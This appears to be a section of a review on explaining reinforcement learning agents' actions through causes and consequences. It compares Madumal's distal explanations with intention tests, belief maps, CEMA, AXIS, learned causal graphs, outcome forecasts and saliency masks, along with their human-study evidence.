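Researchers could run a similar check on the StarCraft agent, since it plays in a simulator. They could change each variable the tree tests, including those the filter removes, and see whether the real agent changes its action. If the tree's threshold of 18 fighting units is right, for example, the agent should usually train a marine when it has 17 and attack when it has 20.

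### Whether "to enable an attack" ascribes an intention

In the preprint's distal explanation, the agent trains a marine "to enable the action attack". When we explain a person's action this way, we give the person's reason for it. According to Malle, whose work Miller reviews, this implies that the person acted intentionally, with a desire and a belief that the action would help fulfil it.

There are good grounds for explaining an agent's behaviour in terms of goals and desires. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) argues that people want such explanations and don't usually look for a list of the features behind a single action. These explanations may not be literally true of people either. Miller says that explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires describes how "we think we think", which may differ from how we actually think.

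The agent's learned values also partly support the wording. Training a marine earns no reward by itself, so a high value for it must reflect the attacks that followed while the agent was learning.

But the value doesn't show which later event produced it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later and a reward of 0.9 that arrives one step later both contribute 0.81. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that when a task has more than one optimal policy, it isn't possible in general to recover the expected future from the learned values. In their example, an agent can take either of two routes to a reward of 2. The value at the start is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't show which route the agent expects to take.

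Their solution is to collect the missing information during training. Whenever the agent updates its value $Q(s,a)$ for an action, their method makes a matching update to a "belief map" $H(s,a)$. This map contains a discounted count of the states and actions expected to follow. Multiplying each count by the corresponding reward and adding up the results gives the original value:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} H(s,a)[s',a'] \cdot R(s',a')$$

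If both tables start at zero, this equation holds throughout training, so the belief map shows which expected events the value is based on. The equation isn't guaranteed to hold for agents that use deep neural networks.

An agent's expectations can differ from what happens. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience. Its belief map gave a higher chance of going bust after taking another card than a well-trained agent's map did, which explained why it stopped taking cards early. Madumal's network forecasts an agent's next action, so it would show that this agent was about to stop, but not the mistaken expectation that led it to stop.

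Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test for intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once that outcome was guaranteed. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them.

Researchers can apply the test to a trained agent by bringing about the outcome themselves and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. In the game CoinRun, the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level, and an agent trained on such levels seems to be trying to get it. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin.

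The CoinRun result also raises doubts about the goals in Madumal's explanations. A causal graph for CoinRun would probably end with the coin, so Madumal's system would explain the agent's moves by a goal that the agent doesn't have.

To apply the test to the StarCraft agent, suppose it has ten marines and is about to train another, and we give it 20 more. If the tree is right, the agent will attack instead, which is some evidence that it was training marines to get an army big enough to attack. An agent that builds an unneeded supply depot out of habit fails the test, because it builds the depot even when it could train marines without it. A distal explanation could use the words "to enable" in both cases.

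Passing the test is still fairly weak evidence of an intention. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural version may ascribe intentions to any system that adapts when its surroundings change. The four-leaf tree, which contains only three thresholds, would also switch from training to attacking if we gave it 20 soldiers.

Finding a plan inside the agent would be stronger evidence. In a belief-desire-intention agent, as *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) explains, the intention results from the agent's current beliefs and desires, so an explainer can look it up. A model-free agent has no separate component for intentions, but it may still learn to plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found plans in the internal representations of a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. By intervening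 on these plans, they showed that the plans affect what the agent does.

We therefore can't assume that the StarCraft agent has no plan to attack just because it is model-free. But correctly predicting an attack doesn't show that the agent planned it, or that it trained marines in order to attack. Without better evidence, a more cautious explanation would be "Training marines makes an attack possible, and this agent usually attacks once it has enough of them." This gives the listener the same prediction without attributing an intention to the agent.

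### Miller's "model of self"

In his survey, Miller defends using a separate model to explain an agent. He argues that an agent needs a "model of self", a model of its own decision-making that exists only for explanation. The model can be an approximation, and he thinks even an already interpretable system, such as a decision tree, could benefit from one. A mechanism that works well for making decisions may be a poor basis for explaining them, as with the coffee robot's 256 stored values.

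This defence works when the model leaves out only details that don't matter to the person asking. Suppose the StarCraft agent starts attacking when it has between 17 and 20 soldiers, depending on their health. The explanation "It attacks when it has about 18 soldiers" is slightly wrong, but a spectator or teammate can use it to predict when the agent will attack, and is more likely to remember it than the exact rule.

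The defence fails when the model leaves out what the person needs to know. A developer checking the taxi agent for mistakes needs to know that it relies on the passenger's description. So does someone investigating why it took a passenger to the wrong place, or someone deciding whether to use it in another city where students go to different stops. For all of them, the simplified explanation is worse than none, because it suggests that the agent is working properly.

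Madumal's tree also has less information than the model Miller describes, which would record events in the decision process, such as when the arthropod program detects certain features in a picture. If the program miscounted a spider's legs, the record could show the mistake. The tree is trained only on states and actions, so it has to infer which features the agent used, and it can get them wrong.

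Miller also points out that the explainer and the listener may have different aims. If the explainer mainly wants to gain the listener's trust, giving a convincing explanation may work better than stating the true cause. The taxi explanation would probably convince most passengers, who would then have no reason to check whether the agent was using their destination.

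## Later systems that explain actions by causes and consequences

The newest explanation systems rely less on a causal graph and more on rerunning the agent from a moment before it acted, with one thing in its surroundings changed, to check whether it still acts the same way. Other systems keep the graph but learn it from data, or replace the single later action in a distal explanation with a forecast of many later events. These systems fix weaknesses in Madumal's two models, but most have not been tested in a human study.

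### Rerunning a scene with one change

Suppose a self-driving car moves into the left lane and a passenger asks why. Gyevnar, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, answer such questions by connecting a language model to a driving simulator. In their system, AXIS, the language model can send the simulator four kinds of query:

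- add a vehicle;
- remove a vehicle;
- make a vehicle do something different from a given moment;
- report what a vehicle was doing at a given moment.

The simulator replays the scene with the change and returns what the vehicles did and the car's rewards. The language model then revises its explanation and can send another query, for up to ten rounds.

The language model DeepSeek-R1 tried two changes to the lane-change scene. When it stopped a second vehicle from merging, the car stayed in its lane. When it removed that vehicle, the lane change was also unnecessary. Its explanation was therefore that the car had changed lanes to avoid the second vehicle.

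Rerunning the simulation gives better evidence of why the car moved left than a surrogate policy can, because the simulator runs the car's own driving program. If the car always moved left at that point regardless of traffic, the rerun on an empty road would have shown it.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenes with up to five vehicles. Another language model, Claude 3.5, stood in for human participants. It rated how well each explanation matched an expert's, from 1 to 5, and then used the explanation to pick the car's goal and next action from four options each. The first number in each pair is for the language model without the simulator, and the second is for AXIS:

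| Language model | Correctness | Goal prediction | Next-action prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00, 3.23 | 0.59, 0.73 | 0.59, 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64, 3.18 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.59, 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14, 3.59 | 0.45, 0.64 | 0.27, 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59, 4.23 | 0.55, 0.68 | 0.59, 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73, 4.00 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.59, 0.50 |

Correctness rose for all five language models, but next-action prediction fell for three of them. The prediction scores have standard errors of about 0.1, so many of these changes could be due to chance. With no explanation, the judge scored 0.56 on goals and 0.53 on actions.

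The correctness scores also favour AXIS for a reason unrelated to the simulator. For each question, the researchers reported the round with the best combination of correctness and preference scores, while the language model without the simulator had no such choice. Picking the best of several attempts raises a score even if the attempts are no better on average. Gyevnar and colleagues plan a study with people, which would be more conclusive than more scores from the judge. All five language models are also well behind the best ones now available, so the absolute scores are weak evidence of what the method could do today.

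An earlier system from the same group did the reruns without a language model. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, called it CEMA. It rewinds the scene to before the car acted and simulates 100 ways in which things could have gone, based on its predictions of where the other vehicles are heading. It then makes two comparisons:

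1. To find the purpose of a lane change, it averages each part of the car's reward, such as journey time, over the runs with a lane change, and subtracts the average over the runs without one.
2. To find the outside causes, it fits a simple statistical model that predicts from the vehicles' behaviour whether the car will change lanes, and ranks the features by their weight.

The first comparison answers Dennett's "what for?" and the second answers a version of "how come?". When a passenger asks why the car will change lanes, CEMA answers that this will decrease the time to the goal. If they ask why, it answers that the vehicle in front will be slower, and if they ask again, that the vehicle will decelerate and turn right. Each answer adds one link to the causal chain, so the passenger decides how many links to hear. This is much closer to Miller's idea of explanation as a conversation than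 Madumal's fixed templates are. The last answer also names a later action, but one taken by another driver.

CEMA still found the main causes when the researchers increased the number of vehicles in one scene to 20, which gave it 180 features to choose from. Its weakness is that the second comparison relies on correlation across the runs. A vehicle that is about to turn right also slows down, so the weights can't clearly show whether the car is responding to the turn or the slowing. With AXIS, a query could make the vehicle slow down without turning.

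Unlike AXIS, CEMA was evaluated with human participants. In a first survey, 54 people watched animations of four scenes and wrote explanations. In a second, 200 people rated ten explanations for each scene, drawn at random from 25 of the best human ones and five of CEMA's. They rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as the human ones. When the survey didn't mark which explanations were CEMA's, CEMA's scored significantly higher, by 0.22 on a five-point scale.

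The result on trust is weaker. People who answered the trust questions after seeing explanations reported slightly more trust than people who answered them before (by 0.11, p < 0.05). But on average fewer than two of the ten explanations they saw for each scene came from CEMA, so the increase can't be attributed to CEMA. The study also had no prediction test.

When several agents interact, one agent's action may matter mainly because of how others respond. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) splits the effect of an action into a part that comes through later actions and a part that comes through changes in the environment. It then divides the first part among the agents using Shapley values, a standard way to share a joint result according to each member's contribution. This split would suit distal explanations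 well. Training a marine destroys nothing by itself, so nearly all of its effect on enemy buildings should come through the later decision to attack.

The same kind of rerun could explain a language-model agent's actions, if someone can restore its surroundings and run it again. Yang and colleagues did this and showed that a misleading tag caused most of an agent's web searches, whatever reason the agent might have given. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a single rerun would prove little. A tester would have to compare how often the agent acts each way over many runs, which is slow if each run takes hours.

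### Learning the causal graph from data

Reruns require a simulator in which someone can override the agents' actions. Once a causal graph exists, it requires only records of past behaviour, but someone had to draw Madumal's graph by hand. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* removes most of that manual work in three steps.

**Causal discovery.** The program takes the variables and the action at one moment as inputs, and the variables at the next moment as outputs. It draws an arrow from input $u_i$ to output $v_j$ only if the two are still related once all the other inputs, $u_{-i}$, are known:

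$$u_i \not\perp v_j \mid u_{-i}$$

For example, the numbers of workers and supply depots rise together. But if the current number of depots and the agent's action determine the next number of depots, the number of workers adds no information, so no arrow runs from it to the next number of depots. Because the inputs come first, every arrow points from an input to a later value.

A neural network learns an equation for each output, giving each input variable a weight that depends on the action. If the program keeps only the arrows whose weight is above a threshold, the single graph becomes an action influence model, with a different set of arrows for each action.

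To extract a chain, the program uses the learned equations and the agent's policy to simulate the most likely next few steps. It then follows the arrows from the variables that the action affects until it reaches a reward.

In one test, an agent had 15 minutes to produce as many marines as possible in StarCraft II. When it built a supply depot, the extracted chain showed two reasons: the agent needs a depot before it can build a barracks, and more depots allow more marines. Madumal's hand-drawn graph has no arrow for the first reason, so learning the graph can recover dependencies that an expert leaves out.

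To measure accuracy, the researchers built an artificial task full of misleading correlations. Their method recovered 99.3% of the true dependencies, compared with 97.0% when learning a separate graph for each action and 90.0% when using the weights without causal discovery. In StarCraft, using the weights alone also produced bad explanations, such as the claim that the number of supply depots naturally grows with time.

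A learned graph can still be wrong about the game. The learned graph had no arrow from workers to money, although more workers collect more minerals, because the agent had rarely tried building more of them. In a simulated moon landing, the program found nothing that affects whether the lander comes to rest, because the data had too few examples to show the cause. The paper concludes that coming to rest isn't an important consideration for the agent, but a gap in the data isn't evidence of what the agent has learned to value.

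People also still choose the variables. The StarCraft interface provides hundreds, which the researchers reduced to six. Zhang and colleagues, who also learn causal graphs, say that graphs with hundreds of variables are still hard to discover and display. They plan to let experts edit the graph and simulate how the policy would change. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes another approach, by Kekić and colleagues (2026), that learns a small causal model that responds to interventions in the same way as the full system. If this works in large games, people would no longer have to choose the variables by hand.

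A more accurate graph of the game doesn't by itself give the agent's reasons, because the policy is a separate network that doesn't have to use the causal model when it picks an action. The model did help shape the StarCraft agent's behaviour, since the agent learned partly from experience that the model simulated. The paper argues that this training makes the agent's explanations more faithful.

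*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar method that, while the agent trains, learns how each state leads to the next. Its predictions reached a correlation of 0.994, and its explanations varied 82% less across similar states than random ones did. But random explanations are a very low standard. The method also measures how the next state depends on the current one, not which features the agent uses.

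### Forecasting what will follow

A taxi with ten units of fuel goes to pick up its passenger. With nine, it refuels first. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, explain the difference by forecasting what will happen at each future step:

| Starting fuel | Refuelling | Pickup | Drop-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Possible, if traffic delays the taxi early on | Steps 4–5 | Steps 9–10 |
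| 9 | Likely, steps 4–12 | From about step 18 | From about step 23 |

This answers one of Miller's bi-factual questions, "Why P in this situation but Q in that one?", and shows a threshold in the taxi's behaviour that an observer would otherwise have to guess.

The method works by undoing a sum. An agent's stored value for an action combines the rewards expected at every later step $h$:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h\, O_h(s,a)$$

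Here $O_h$ is the reward expected $h$ steps later. The total expected reward doesn't show when the rewards arrive, so Ruggeri and colleagues learn a separate total for each horizon and subtract neighbouring totals to get $O_h$. They do the same for events, where $O_h$ is the probability that the event happens at step $h$. For example, if the chance of a drop-off is 0.1 within nine steps and 0.7 within ten, the chance of one at the tenth step is 0.6.

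The method also forecasts the outcomes of actions the agent didn't choose. In one state, the taxi goes south, and a user might ask why it didn't go east. Going south probably leads to a pickup at step 2 and a drop-off at step 7, but with a chance of about 0.5 of running out of fuel on the way. Going east means refuelling first and a longer trip, with a comparable risk of running out in the end. An explanation that mentioned only the goal of delivering the passenger would leave out the fuel risk. A developer who sees that risk in the forecast may well decide to give the agent a larger penalty for running out of fuel.

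The forecasts were accurate on average but not in every case. The largest error in a forecast probability ranged from 0.12 to 0.28, depending on the event, for actions the taxi chose, and from 0.21 to 0.78 for actions it didn't choose. A contrastive answer uses both forecasts, so it's only as reliable as the worse one. Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on one small task, without human participants.

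Comparing two forecasts comes close to testing whether one action enables another. Suppose an agent builds a supply depot it doesn't need and then trains a marine. The comparison would show that the agent could train the marine just as well without the depot, which Madumal's network can't detect. But the forecast changes only the first action, and afterwards the agent follows its usual policy. If the agent needs a barracks and does something else first, it will probably build the barracks a moment later and then train the marine. The comparison would show only a delay, even though the marine depends on the barracks. A proper test would have to keep the agent from building a barracks for the whole forecast.

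The idea of explaining actions by their consequences goes back to van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with a forest, traps and a monster. A user can ask why it goes up and then right instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. The foil here is a whole route, not a single action. The method proceeds in four steps:

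1. Add a bonus to the agent's values for the actions in the user's route. The bonus fades with distance, so the agent later returns to its own policy.
2. Simulate the most likely course of both routes.
3. Translate the states and outcomes into terms a person knows, such as "next to a trap".
4. Report the consequences that occur on the agent's route but not on the user's.

The answer follows a template describing what the agent will mostly do over the next few actions (such as go up), the situations it will come across, and their good and bad results.

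Ruggeri and colleagues object that the most likely course can leave out most of what might happen. In their taxi example, each move has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic. The most likely course of a ten-move trip therefore has no delays, but only about 35% of trips (0.9¹⁰) go that way. An explanation based on the most likely course would leave out the possibility of running out of fuel.

In a pilot study by van der Waa and colleagues, which measured preference but not understanding, 82 people compared pairs of explanations. They tended to prefer explanations of the agent's overall strategy to explanations of a single action, and explanations with more information to those with less. The researchers note that the best single action was usually obvious in a grid as simple as the study's.

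These systems forecast what will happen under the agent's policy, which can differ from what the agent learned to expect. Yau and colleagues record these learned expectations during training as belief maps, which can also be used to answer contrastive questions. By subtracting the maps for a taxi's best and second-best actions, they found one state with two different but equally good routes, and another in which the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck in place. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, change the agent's estimator so that it outputs the next several expected rewards separately instead of their sum. This shows when the agent expects a reward, but not which events will produce it.

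*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides the agent's expectations by source of reward or penalty instead of by time. While the agent trains, a separate model for each source learns how strongly that source influences each state. When a user suggests another action, the system simulates both courses and compares the influences along them. In a simple grid, the explanation might be that going down would take the agent through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles, and "going up feels safer". The word "feels" goes too far, since the models only output numbers.

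Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested this with 81 people. Each participant predicted whether an agent would go up or down in three grids. The researchers chose the dangerous object after the first prediction so that it was always wrong, and then counted the other two:

| Explanation | Both later predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential | 85.7% |
| Average expected reward of each route | 66.7% |
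| Map of expected rewards | 63.2% |
| None | 55.0% |

Only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was significant. With about 20 people in each group, the study couldn't reliably detect a difference of 20 percentage points between experiential explanations and the other kinds. The experiential explanation also named the dangerous object, which participants needed to know. A plain sentence such as "Blue squares are dangerous" might have worked just as well.

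In Crafter, a more complex game of gathering materials and making tools, the same method produces something close to a distal explanation. According to this explanation, the agent got its wood from the sparse forest, which led it to prioritise building a table and a stone pickaxe next, whereas in the dense forest it would have had to deal with zombies. Alabdulkarim and colleagues did not test these longer explanations on people. They would suit a new study because they name several later steps in an unfamiliar order.

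A forecast also doesn't distinguish an agent's goals from the side effects of its actions. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot surgeon that operates to save a patient but causes the patient's death. The robot didn't intend the death. Even if the patient had been certain to die without surgery, not operating would still have been the worse option for the robot. Similarly, running out of fuel is a possible side effect of the taxi's actions, so it belongs in the taxi's forecast but not in a list of its goals. Showing the expected reward for each event, as Ruggeri and colleagues do, helps readers tell goals from side effects.

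### Finding the causes inside the agent

Saliency maps, a common method for agents that play from images, highlight the parts of the screen that influence the agent's choice, which none of these forecasts shows. But the maps can mislead. In the game Breakout, they seemed to show that an agent was aiming for a tunnel through the bricks. When researchers mirrored the bricks near the tunnel, the highlighting disappeared, so the agent had not learned to aim at tunnels in general.

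Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate mask for each source of reward to hide most of the screen. Each mask has to keep enough of it to predict that reward, keep as little else as possible, and overlap little with the other masks.

In the game Gopher, a farmer earns 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. At one point the agent moves left instead of moving left and striking. Its expected reward from the gopher is higher for moving, and the masks highlight the farmer and the gopher. Lu and colleagues conclude that the agent is getting into position to earn both rewards before striking upwards. The masks don't show the later strike. The researchers inferred it themselves, much as Madumal's system adds a predicted attack.

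To check the masks, the researchers counted how often the agent made the same choice with the masked screen as with the full one. In Gopher, masks that kept about 11% of the information preserved 84.6% of the choices. In Ms. Pac-Man, masks that kept about 44% preserved only 65.8%, while those that kept 93% preserved 88.2%. About a third of the agent's choices in Ms. Pac-Man therefore depended on something the tighter masks had hidden, even though the hidden parts weren't needed for predicting rewards.

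Lu and colleagues also trained a version of the agent that sees only the masked screen. Its explanation can't leave out anything the agent uses, because the agent never receives the hidden parts of the screen. But in Ms. Pac-Man it scored 19.75, compared with 29.94 when the masks were looser. The approach also needs a task with several sources of reward, and the researchers had to specify in advance that some things, such as the on-screen score, should have no effect.

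Unlike a model-free agent, an agent that plans with an explicit model has a planning procedure that can serve as the causal model. Gyevnar and Wang's group describe work by Nashed and colleagues that turns the steps of solving a Markov decision process into a structural causal model. An explanation from such a model cites what went into the agent's own calculation, so there is no need to infer the reasons from its behaviour.

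### How contrast and conditions help people

Most of these systems offer contrastive answers based on Miller's survey, but experiments with reinforcement learning agents give mixed support for this approach. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared complete descriptions of an agent's policy with descriptions of how it differs from a policy the person already knows. Complete descriptions were generally more effective when they were no longer than the contrastive ones, and no worse when they were longer. A contrastive description leaves out what the two policies share, so the reader has to remember it.

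Contrast helped in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), where people judged whether a change to an agent had improved it. Those who saw situations that highlighted the main differences between the old and new versions judged best across different game boards. People who saw both versions on the board where they had given feedback judged best on that board, but worse in general (p = 0.003). Contrast may have worked better here than in Narayanan's study because the task itself was to compare two versions.

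*BXRL* (2026) argues for explaining behaviours, meaning tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations, instead of single actions. If someone asks why an agent keeps building supply depots, a chain extracted for one depot doesn't explain the tendency. This argument fits the preference for strategy-level explanations in van der Waa's pilot.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) comes closest to testing whether people understand what makes a later action possible. Participants saw a map on which a team of agents had failed to do a task, with an explanation of which conditions were not met. They then predicted what would happen on a second map. They also answered questions about which tasks could come next. People answered more questions correctly with the new explanations than with a baseline, probably because the explanations separated what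 was certain from what was only possible. A distal explanation could include the same distinction, for example that marines are necessary for an attack but don't guarantee one.

All of this evidence comes from small or simplified environments. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that methods that look for a similar state in which the agent would act differently have so far worked only in settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

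### The systems compared

The table classes a system as testing whether an earlier action enables a later one if the system checks what happens without the earlier action. Otherwise, it classes the system as only predicting the later action.

| System | Question it answers | Source of the causal structure | Does it name a later action? | Enabled or predicted? | Human evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
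| Causal system, Madumal and colleagues | Why this action, or why not another? | Hand-drawn graph, learned equations | No | Neither | 120 people; better prediction than with no explanation |
| Madumal's distal system | The same, plus what the action leads to | Hand-drawn graph, imitation tree | Yes | Predicted | 90 people; clear gain over causal explanations in one of three scenarios |
| *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* | How does this action lead to reward? | Graph learned from data | Only in the simulation behind the chain | Tests dependence between variables, not actions | None |
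| van der Waa and colleagues | Why this route and not mine? | Simulation with a transition model | Yes | Predicted, then compared with the user's route | 82 people; preferences only |
| Yau and colleagues | What did the agent expect to follow? | None; expectations recorded in training | Yes, as a map | Predicted, for each first action | None |
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | Why not my suggestion? | None; influence of each reward source, plus simulation | In Crafter | Predicted, then compared with the suggestion | 81 people; better prediction than with no explanation |
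| Ruggeri and colleagues | What will happen, and when? | None; forecasts learned from experience | Yes, with probabilities | Partly tested, by changing the first action only | None |
| Lu and colleagues | Which parts of the screen matter? | Assumed graph, learned masks | No | Neither | None |
| CEMA, Gyevnar and colleagues | What for, and because of whom? | Simulated alternatives | Yes, often another driver's | Predicted | 200 people; ratings and trust only |
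| AXIS, Gyevnar and colleagues | Why, and what if? | Reruns chosen by a language model | Sometimes | Can test it, if the language model sends the right query | None; a language model judged |
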